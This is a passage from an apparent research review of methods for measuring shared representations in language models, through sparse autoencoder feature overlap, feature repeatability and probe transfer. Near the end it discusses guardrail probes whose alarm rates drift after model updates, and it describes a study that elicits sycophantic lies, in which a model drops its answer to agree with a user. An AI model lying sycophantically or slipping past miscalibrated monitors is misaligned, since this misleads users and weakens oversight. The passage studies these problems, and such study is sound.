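One explanation is that the score mostly reflects activations unrelated to meaning. Some features activate weakly because the model is uncertain or the dictionary is imperfect, and others track position in the text. Longer texts give such features more chances to appear in both sets, so saturation is one form of this explanation. The other explanation is that the model builds a richer representation as it processes more of the text, and this representation is more alike across languages.

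To separate the two, they computed the IoU between the English and French versions of each paragraph's first sentence, then did the same for its last sentence. On average, last sentences are not longer than first ones, so accidental activations should affect both equally. A richer representation should raise the score of the last sentence, because the model has already processed the rest of the paragraph. The last sentence tended to have the higher IoU.

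As a control, Jermyn and Gurnee paired sentences from unrelated paragraphs. Unrelated first sentences overlapped more than unrelated last ones. They interpret this as further evidence of a richer representation, presumably because a representation that has become more specific to one topic shares less with a representation of another topic.

The main comparison is good evidence that context increases the overlap between translations, since saturation affects sentences of equal length equally. The control also makes it unlikely that last sentences score higher just because they are more generic, as generic sentences would overlap more with unrelated ones too. But the control result could also be due to features that mark the start of a document, which would be active in every first sentence and so increase the overlap between unrelated first sentences. These features can't explain the main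 result, because they would also raise the score of translated first sentences.

It is unclear how much of the original trend comes from context. Pooled sets grow with length regardless of what the model represents, so saturation probably contributes, though context may too. A sharper test would compare a fixed number of tokens, such as 20, and vary only the amount of text before them. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

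A richer representation also doesn't necessarily mean that any particular concept is shared more. For example, the last sentence of an article about tennis might mention a small crowd. The features that raise the sentence's IoU between English and French could all concern tennis, while the features for smallness still differ between the two languages.

### Three counts that don't compare

Other studies have found much higher and much lower overlap. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the overlap between the features of English and those of the other four languages rose from about 77% to 84% as English's share of the training text rose from 20% to 90%. The other languages' features overlapped more with each other, averaging 89% in the model trained on the least English.

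These percentages divide by the size of one language's set. If the sets were equal in size, 77% and 84% would correspond to IoUs of 0.63 and 0.72. The paper's definition of the sets is a more serious problem. To count as French, a feature must be active on at least 3% of tokens, and at least half of the text sequences that activate it must be French. Each sequence is in one language, so a feature can be both French and English only if those sequences are split exactly equally between the two. Sets defined this way would have almost nothing in common, so the actual calculation must have differed from the printed definition. Until someone establishes how it differed, neither the level of overlap nor its rise can be interpreted with confidence.

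Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) report a far smaller number in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They found 503 language-shared features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. They first kept only features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one of fifteen languages. They then assigned each feature to every language in which it was active at least half as often as in its top language. They counted the 540 features assigned to one language as specific and those assigned to several as shared.

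The 503 shared features are 0.024% of the dictionary and 48% of the 1,043 features in the two groups. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many concepts the languages share, because the filter excludes nearly all concepts. It requires a feature to be active on 10% of tokens, about 400 times the dictionary's average of 0.024%. A feature for smallness, for example, would have to be active on one token in ten. The features that remain probably mostly concern grammar, punctuation and style.

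The filter may also explain why the two studies found sharing in different layers. Lindsey and colleagues found the least overlap in the first and last layers. Andrylie and colleagues found that features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in early to middle layers, while those shared by two to eight languages were mostly in middle to late layers.

Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, reported the highest figure for a different kind of context, in which two models exchange internal vectors instead of text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on these vectors and recorded which features were active during each of nine tasks, including mathematics, medicine and programming. The average IoU between tasks was 0.906, but only 50 features were ever active.

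With so few live features, a score of 0.906 could arise even if the tasks had no special relationship. If each task used a random 95% of the 50 live features, the expected IoU would be $0.95/1.05$, or 0.905. If the random sets were also drawn from the other 4,046 features, the expected IoU would be about 0.006, and 0.906 would look extraordinary. Wu and Zhu warn that saturation may inflate the score, and they call for baselines that use sets of the same size and for similarity measures that account for frequency.

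| Study | Reported overlap | What it measures | Which features count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | More than twice that of a smaller model | IoU between translated paragraphs | Active on any token |
| Karne | 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences | IoU between translated paraphrases | Active on the last token |
| Harrasse and colleagues | 77% to 84% | Fraction of one language's set | Active on at least 3% of tokens, and tied to one language |
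| Andrylie and colleagues | 503 features | Number assigned to two or more languages | Active on over 10% of tokens and in 98% of examples in some language |
| Wu and Zhu | 0.906 | IoU between tasks | Active anywhere in a task |

No formula converts one row into another. Even with the same definition, two studies could get different scores because they used different dictionaries. When Karne used a dictionary with sixteen times as many features, every overlap score fell, though the comparisons ranked in the same order. The IoU between Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script was 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.73 for Gemma. That gap can't be attributed to the models, because the dictionaries also differed in size and training method.

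### Cut-offs, strength and frequency

Even for one pair of sentences and one dictionary, the measured overlap depends on when a feature counts as active and how much weight each feature gets. Suppose these six features are active on an English sentence, its French translation, or both, with the strengths shown.

| Feature | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Smallness | 8 | 6 |
| Adjective | 5 | 4 |
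| Punctuation | 20 | 18 |
| English text | 30 | 0 |
| French text | 0 | 30 |
| Unexplained faint feature | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Four of the six are active in both languages, so the IoU is 0.67. With a cut-off of 1, the faint feature drops out and the IoU is 0.60. To weight by strength, one can write $a_f$ and $b_f$ for the strengths of feature $f$ in the two texts and compute

$$\frac{\sum_f\min(a_f,b_f)}{\sum_f\max(a_f,b_f)}$$

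This gives 0.30 because the two language features are so strong. Suppose punctuation and the two language features are the frequent ones. An analyst who keeps only the frequent features then gets 0.33, and one who removes the frequent features gets 1. The smallness feature is the same in all five calculations.

*Cut-offs.* Most studies count a feature as active if its activation is nonzero, but the dictionary's design determines which activations are nonzero. Karne's dictionary sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Of the active features, 11.6% were within 10% of their thresholds, so slightly higher thresholds would remove two or three of the 22. The dictionary that Andrylie and colleagues used keeps at most the 32 strongest features on each token, so the 32nd counts even if its activation is weak.

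Features with small activations can distort other scores as well. Harrasse and colleagues traced a jump in their multilingual score at the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B to such features, which had little effect on how well the transcoder worked but a large effect on the score.

In Lindsey and colleagues' paragraph experiment, a higher cut-off should lower the baseline by removing accidental activations. It could raise or lower the score for translations, depending on whether the removed features were in both sets. In Andrylie and colleagues' count, relaxing the 10% rule can only add shared features, while requiring a feature to be more than half as active as in its top language can only remove them.

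None of the scores in the comparison table accounts for how strongly a feature activates. A feature with strength 30 in English and 1 in French counts as fully shared in an IoU, though it may have almost no effect on the French output. Weighting features by strength would correct this, but the features with the largest activations would then influence the score most, and these may mark the language or the punctuation. Wu and Zhu's tasks might look less alike with this weighting, because they could use the same 50 features at very different strengths.

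*False Friends Are Not Foes* measures vocabulary overlap both by the IoU of the two vocabularies and by the fraction of all the words and word pieces in a corpus that belong to the shared vocabulary. The second measure counts a common word every time it occurs. Feature overlap can be weighted by frequency in the same way. If the 60 shared features in the earlier example produced 900 of the English text's 1,000 activations, the frequency-weighted overlap would be 90% for English, while the IoU would still be 0.43.

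The multilingual score of Harrasse and colleagues, which shows sharing by layer, also depends on frequency. For each feature they find the fraction $p_l$ of its active sequences that are in language $l$, and compute the entropy of these fractions, scaled to run from 0 for one language to 1 for an even spread over all five:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\ln p_l$$

They then weight each feature by how often it is active. Most of the very frequent features are specific to one language and occur mainly in late layers, so the weighting probably makes the drop in sharing there larger. An entropy score also depends more on how many languages a feature covers than on how evenly it covers them. A feature split equally between English and French scores 0.43, while one that is 80% English and 5% each of the other four languages scores 0.48.

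### Counting features for one concept

All these counts cover whatever the texts contain. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of slang, narrows the count to one property. For each feature it computes

$$\Delta=P(\text{active}\mid\text{slang})-P(\text{active}\mid\text{literal})$$

at the position of the target term. It ranks all 131,072 features by $\Delta$ in each language and looks for features that appear in the top 100 of several languages. Punctuation features and features for the language itself mostly drop out, because they are about as active in literal sentences as in slang. For smallness, one could rank features by how much more often they are active on "small" than on "large".

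Two random lists of 100 would have only 0.08 features in common on average, so even a handful of shared features would be more than expected by chance. A better baseline would shuffle the slang and literal labels within each language and rank the features again, since frequent features can show large differences by accident. The fixed length of the lists can also hide overlap. If only ten features in each language track slang, noise would fill the other ninety places, and two languages with all ten in common would appear to share 10%. *A Universal Vibe?* notes that removing rarely active features before ranking would change the size of the overlap.

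A feature common to two languages may be inactive in a third. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically generated labels described content, such as "musical instruments" or "diseases". In a late layer, these features were inactive on 7% of English paraphrases but on 30% of Serbian translations. The rate was 26% for Serbian in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic, although the two versions contained the same words. Choosing features by their activity in English and Russian favours those languages, so the gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller for features chosen in another way.

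Karne then inspected 60 of the failures by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the texts that activated the feature most strongly. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in the Serbian sentence in only 58% of cases. In the rest, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some other reason, so even a feature that two languages clearly share may not represent the concept in its label.

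## Checking that the features themselves are repeatable

When Karne switched to a dictionary with sixteen times as many features, every overlap score fell, although the model and the sentences stayed the same. Changing only the random seed used to train the SAE can also affect the scores. Training starts from random numbers, so repeating it with a different seed produces a different set of features. If the first dictionary has one smallness feature for both English and French, and the second has a separate one for each language, a researcher will find a shared concept only with the first.

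An overlap count can stay the same even if the features being counted change. For example, English and French could share 60% of their features in each of two dictionaries that barely resemble each other. Most of the evidence so far concerns whether features recur across dictionaries, so we can use it to judge how much to worry about a count, but not to estimate how much the count would change.

### Matching features from two dictionaries

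The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a researcher comparing two dictionaries must first work out which features correspond. Each feature has a decoder vector, which is its direction, and an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation. Researchers usually compare features by the cosine between their decoder vectors.

The simplest method pairs each feature with its *nearest match*, the most similar feature in the other dictionary, so several features may share a match. *One-to-one matching* uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose one dictionary has features for "small" and "tiny", and their cosines with the other dictionary's "small" feature are 0.95 and 0.75. If nothing else in the other dictionary is similar, both features have a good nearest match, but one-to-one matching can give only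 one of them a good match.

The choice between the two methods rarely matters much in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that they selected almost the same features, with an IoU of 0.978. The other criteria for a match can matter far more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on pictures of handwritten digits with three random seeds. In one setting, 48% of features had a nearest match with a decoder cosine above 0.7. This fell to 1.7% when the encoder and decoder matchings also had to agree and both cosines had to exceed 0.7.

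### Where the 0.7 cut-off came from

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, chose a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 after an exploratory analysis of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They added features from a dictionary of 1,536 to a dictionary of 768, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features whose highest cosine similarity with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error because they contributed something new. More similar features tended to increase it because the enlarged dictionary represented the same thing twice. In the same analysis of two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, the boundary was 0.4. Later studies nonetheless applied 0.7 to other models.

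Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so they are not duplicates, but they are far more similar than chance would produce. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the nearest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with it.

The distribution of cosines determines how much the exact cut-off matters. If 40% of features have a match near 0.9 and the rest have one near 0.3, any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.8 gives the same answer. If the cosines are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, 50% of features count as shared at a cut-off of 0.6 and 25% at 0.8.

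*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports two peaks in cosine similarity for an SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and the other pairs averaged 0.33. The two peaks make the choice of cut-off less arbitrary here, but a cut-off of 0.7 is close to the first group's average, so it probably excludes many pairs that a cut-off between the peaks would include. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off for several types of SAE on GPT-2, the fraction of repeatable features fell, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

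### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the random seed. The strict definition counts a feature as shared if the matchings agree and both cosines are at least 0.7. By that definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

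Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in a second SAE was unrelated to them, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore be missing from an SAE trained with a different seed.

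These percentages limit the overlap one can expect between two dictionaries, such as one trained on English text and another on French. If two SAEs trained on identical data share only 42% of their features, an overlap of 40% between the English and French dictionaries would be almost as high as possible. The limit does not apply to the overlap between English and French within one dictionary.

To measure how repeatable each feature is, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95, requiring a decoder cosine of only 0.7 for a match. About 52% of features were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, which implies that the features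 between the two extremes reappeared in about 60% of them on average.

This 75% is the figure to compare with the 42% from Pythia, because it is the fraction of features that two of the GPT-2 SAEs would share on average. The models differ, and so do the definitions of a shared feature, because Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoders to match.

### What raises or lowers the fraction

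The way a dictionary limits the number of active features has a large effect on repeatability. *TopK* SAEs, like the one Andrylie and colleagues used, fix the number of active features per token, and *JumpReLU* SAEs, like Karne's, use learned thresholds. Training for *ReLU* SAEs instead penalises the total strength of all active features. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2, with dictionaries of the same size.

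| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

The ReLU dictionary was the most repeatable but reconstructed the activations least well. Allowing more active features made TopK dictionaries less repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose also found.

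Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries, but the trend is not universal. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 on Pythia-160M, the stable fraction fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7 but rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4.

Longer training helps up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

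Some earlier studies found that many more features matched. Leask and colleagues reported that 94% of features matched between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also found similar features across seeds in SAEs trained on GPT-2 in the standard way. The similarity disappeared when the SAEs were trained only to preserve the model's output, so many different sets of features can produce the same output. Paulo and Belrose attribute the earlier results to smaller dictionaries and to ReLU. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Braun and colleagues' dictionaries started with 46,080 features, more than the 32,768 that gave 42%. The type of SAE probably matters more. Leask and colleagues also used the looser definition of a match, which pairs each feature with its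 nearest match and compares only decoder vectors.

The training recipe can also change the result. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the fraction of features still in use that met the strict definition rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left most features unused (one dictionary went from 16,384 features in use to 1,699), and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary would have given much of the same benefit.

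High repeatability can also be an artefact of a common starting point. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to examples in the data and had seemed unusually stable. When they started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same data-derived directions, these matched each other better than the archetypal ones did. On Pythia-160M, the mismatch score was 0.200 with random starting points, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.112 for ordinary SAEs with the same start. Agreement between the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, is also weak evidence of repeatability because, according to Paulo and Belrose, its makers initialised every SAE with the same seed.

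### Different features, the same region

Even if only 30% of a dictionary's features recur, the other 70% may not be accidents of training, and counting them may still reveal something about the model. The GPT-2 experiments give two reasons to think so.

First, features that fail to recur, called unstable features, contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's prediction of the next word. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable features from the reconstruction, and then groups of unstable ones four times as large, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or the prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases like "no longer" or to groups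 of related words. A feature for smallness is therefore more likely to be stable than one that responds to spelling.

This comparison averages over ordinary text, so it could miss a feature that matters a lot in rare situations. Someone looking for deception would need to repeat the comparison on texts where deception occurs.

Second, unstable features in different SAEs lie in much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues identified the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features. These directions accounted for other SAEs' unstable features nearly as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. The shared region is fairly large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features.

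A region can recur across seeds even when the features in it do not. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with an artificial dictionary of 100 known features in 32 dimensions, twenty of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on the resulting data recovered the other eighty almost perfectly every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane and each seed led to a different set. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

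So the other dictionary may still contain the information in an unmatched feature. For a concept that falls in such a region, comparing the whole region across languages or training a probe is better than counting features. The stable features also reflect something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the fraction of stable features fell sharply, even though automatically generated feature descriptions could still score well.

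The missing 70% in Llama 3 8B may still matter. The largest model in the 2026 study has only two billion parameters, and at one layer of Pythia-160M the unstable fraction reached 47% with 65,536 features. The pessimistic reading is too strong as a general rule, but nobody has tested it on the dictionary that produced the 30% figure.

### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can have the same decoder vector but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched features do. The models were two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output, then removed its match from an SAE with another seed and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error, summed over all the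 test images, is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

In three settings with 2,560 pairs each, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder vectors stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. When the SAEs were trained on random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. The matches therefore reflect real correspondence, but how often they lead to the same effect varies widely. The 12% came from the SAEs with the most active features per token (552) and the 70% from those with the fewest (76), in line with the results on language models. With a stricter bound of 0.1, the lowest and highest pass rates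 were 7.5% and 61%, and with a looser bound of 0.5 they were 16% and 75%.

Li also looked for cosine cut-offs that would predict which pairs pass. The best cut-offs in a separate development setting were 0.96 for decoder vectors and 0.71 for encoder vectors. These gave the wrong prediction for at most 3.4% of pairs when applied unchanged to the three settings. The usual cut-off of 0.7 was too lenient. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed.

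The arithmetic explains why. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error equals

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how closely the two features' strengths agree across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favourable $r$, this is no lower than $1-c^2\rho^2$. If $c$ is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, so the pair can't meet a bound of 0.25 at that layer, even if the two features are active in exactly the same places. The decoder cosine must be at least 0.87. The later layers can change the error, but errors at the two points ranked the pairs similarly.

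A cut-off of 0.7 may be enough to claim that two dictionaries have related features. Claiming that the features are interchangeable requires a much higher cut-off or a direct test. Whether a cut-off of 0.96 suits language models is unknown.

### When one feature becomes several

Larger dictionaries often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, a process called *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. Features can also combine. A small dictionary might represent a blue square with one feature for blue and another for square, while a larger one has a single feature for blue squares. Training favors the combined feature because it needs only one active feature instead of two.

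Features that combine a meaning with a language are a particular problem when comparing languages. Suppose a dictionary has to represent "small", "large" and "hot" in English, French and Chinese. With six features, it can have one for each meaning and one for each language. English and French then share three of the five features they use, an IoU of 0.6. With nine features, it can have one for each meaning in each language, and the IoU is 0. The model is the same in both cases, so the IoU of 0 is false evidence against sharing.

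The decoder vectors can reveal the problem. If the "English small" feature is an equal mixture of a direction for smallness and a perpendicular one for English, and the "French small" feature is built the same way, their cosine is 0.5, which is below a cut-off of 0.7 but far above chance. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. The same method could show whether two language-specific features share a smallness component.

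Features do not always split as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, studied models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. One feature, for words beginning with "a", became harder to find in medium-sized dictionaries and easier again in the largest. This difficulty disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features had caused it. However, TopK dictionaries with more active features were less repeatable.

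Splitting does not explain every failure to match. Li tried replacing each match with a sum of up to eight features from the second SAE, and then with a weighted combination of all its features. In each of the three settings, at most 62 more pairs out of 2,560 passed. However, the SAEs within each setting were the same size, so there was less reason to expect splitting than between a small SAE and a large one.

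### Repeating the count

Researchers who report what fraction of features two contexts share should repeat the count with several dictionaries and report the spread. The dictionaries need independent random seeds, and at least some should differ in size or in the number of active features. Three seeds, as Jedryszek and Crook used, are enough to reveal a serious problem, but five, as Li used, show the range better. The baseline for unrelated texts also depends on the dictionary, so it should be repeated with each one.

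Suppose English and French translations have an IoU of 0.39 in one dictionary, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If five dictionaries give values between 0.36 and 0.42, with similar baselines, the overlap is repeatable even if many of the features are not. If the values range from 0.20 to 0.55, the 0.39 reflects the dictionary more than the model. Overlap that is steady across seeds but falls as dictionaries grow would suggest feature splitting.

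It also helps to report how well the dictionaries match. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritise consistent features, proposes a single score that approaches 1 when separate training runs produce nearly the same dictionary. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, trains three SAEs per network and reports the fraction of matches above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so readers can see how much the result depends on the cut-off.

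Another option is to count only features that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations almost as well. A count based on it would give less information about rare or unstable features, so it should accompany the full count.

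To test a single concept, a researcher can search each dictionary for the features that best distinguish "small" from "large" in English, then check whether those features do the same in French. Finding such a feature in nine of ten dictionaries is much stronger evidence than finding it after training only one.

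## Testing whether a probe carries over

Probing does not require a dictionary, so it avoids the problem of features that change from one training run to the next. If a probe trained on English sentences still ranks "small" above "large" when a researcher applies it unchanged to French sentences, that is the most direct evidence of a shared representation. However, both high and low scores are easy to misread.

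### Train, freeze, test

A full test of transfer from context A to context B has six steps:

1. Split the data by item before training anything. If "Paris is the capital of France" is in the English training set, its translation should not be in the French test set, because a probe that had only memorised the fact would pass.
2. Choose the layer, token position and probe settings using A alone, and train the probe on A.
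3. Freeze the weights, the offset, any rescaling of the activations and the cut-off.
4. Apply the frozen probe to the test items in B and compute its AUROC.
5. Train another probe on B, with the same number of examples, and test it on the same items.
6. Train a third probe on all the contexts together and test it in each.

Repeating the test for every ordered pair of contexts gives a matrix of results, with a row for each training context and a column for each test context. Both directions are necessary because a probe trained on context A may work on B even when a probe trained on B fails on A.

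*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) shows why step 5 matters. It tests truthfulness probes in three models on English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The best English probes scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on English, depending on the model, while English-trained probes scored at least 0.876 on Hinglish. The Hinglish scores were probably higher because the test was easier, since probes trained on Hinglish scored 0.89 to 0.99 on it. Comparing transferred probes with these native probes is therefore fairer than comparing them with their own scores on English. In 10 of 12 conditions, the transferred probe scored within 0.05 of the native one.

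One way to measure transfer is to divide the transferred probe's advantage over guessing by the native probe's. If guessing scores 0.50, the transferred probe 0.80 and the native probe 0.85, the result is 0.30/0.35, or 86%. Dividing the raw scores gives 94%, which is too high because random guessing would get 59% on that scale.

Choosing a probe's settings by their transfer scores would inflate the result, just as reporting only the best layer inflates similarity scores. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation in four languages, chooses each model's layer and token position by accuracy within a language before measuring transfer. Transfer was high for most language pairs.

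A matrix also contains less evidence than its size suggests. Rahbar's seventeen languages gave 272 transfer scores, but each language appears in 32 of them, so one unusual language can create an apparent trend. The decline in transfer with distance between languages was still evident when Rahbar treated languages, not pairs, as the units of evidence. The steering results showed a similar trend, but its *p*-value rose from 0.0006 over pairs to 0.155 over languages.

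### Controls for what the probe has learned

A probe may score well in the context it was trained on because of its own ability to learn. A probe for parts of speech can memorise that "walk" is a verb without reading anything about grammar from the activation. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, relabel the data to match, and train again. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the same method. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control is better evidence that the activation encodes the property than one that scores 97% and 94%.

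*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a weakness in this reasoning. Its probe scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although another test suggested that this probe was the least able to learn a task by itself. Activations contain information about which word is present, and a probe can use it to solve the control task. A high control score therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the task by itself.

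A control designed around a particular shortcut is often more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the position cue and removes every other cue. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

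Shuffled labels can also serve as a control for transfer. Memorised English words help a probe little in French, so the greater risk is a cue that occurs in both contexts, such as a prompt template, a topic or a difference in length. To check for a template cue, the researcher can shuffle the labels in context A among items with the same template, train a probe on them and test it in context B with the correct labels. Any accuracy above chance must come from the template.

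### When the ranking survives and the cut-off fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor also needs a cut-off above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a harmfulness probe's scores on English prompts average 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A cut-off of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 95% of the harmful ones. If every score is 1.3 higher in French, the AUROC is still 0.998, but the same cut-off flags 15% of the harmless prompts. If every score is 1.3 lower, it flags almost no harmless prompts but misses over a third of the harmful ones.

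Shifts like this are likely between languages, because a constant vector that marks a text as French changes every score by the same amount. They also occur when a developer updates a model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze harmfulness probes with cut-offs set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with updated public versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. The spread of the scores also changed, so a uniform shift only partly explains these results.

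The cut-off can be reset without harmful examples. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to its target by setting a new cut-off on harmless prompts run through the updated model. A report on transfer should therefore give the AUROC, the error rates at the original cut-off and the error rates after resetting it. If only the error rates at the original cut-off are poor, the two contexts share a direction but have different zero points along it.

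### A common direction that a single-domain probe misses

The two contexts may have a direction in common even when the ranking fails as well, as a two-dimensional example shows.

Suppose each coordinate has independent noise with variance 1. In domain 1, the average true statement differs from the average false one by $(1, 2)$, and in domain 2 by $(1, -2)$. The first coordinate separates true from false in the same way in both domains, while the second separates them more strongly but with opposite signs in the two domains.

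A difference-of-means probe uses the difference between the class averages as its direction $\mathbf{w}$. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference in the domain where the researcher tests it, and the noise follows a bell curve, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}{\sqrt{2}\,\|\mathbf{w}\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For the domain 1 probe, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is $1+4=5$ at home and $1-4=-3$ away.

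| Probe trained on | Direction | AUROC in domain 1 | AUROC in domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | (1, 2) | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Domain 2 | (1, −2) | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Each single-domain probe relies on the stronger coordinate, which reverses in the other domain. When the researcher trains one probe on both domains, the conflicting parts cancel and the common direction remains. In each domain, this joint probe performs worse than the probe trained only on that domain because it doesn't use the stronger signal. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a joint probe may find enough other directions to make up for the loss.

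### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes what looks like a large-scale version of this example in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers built sets of true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (e.g. about Frodo or Peter Pan) and ethical. They averaged the layer 33 activations over the model's response and trained a logistic-regression probe on each type.

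They also built two sets of lies. For *sycophantic* lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the user. The honest examples used the same question and biography, but the user favoured the model's original answer. In the *expectation-inverted* set, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expected false statements, so true ones counted as lies.

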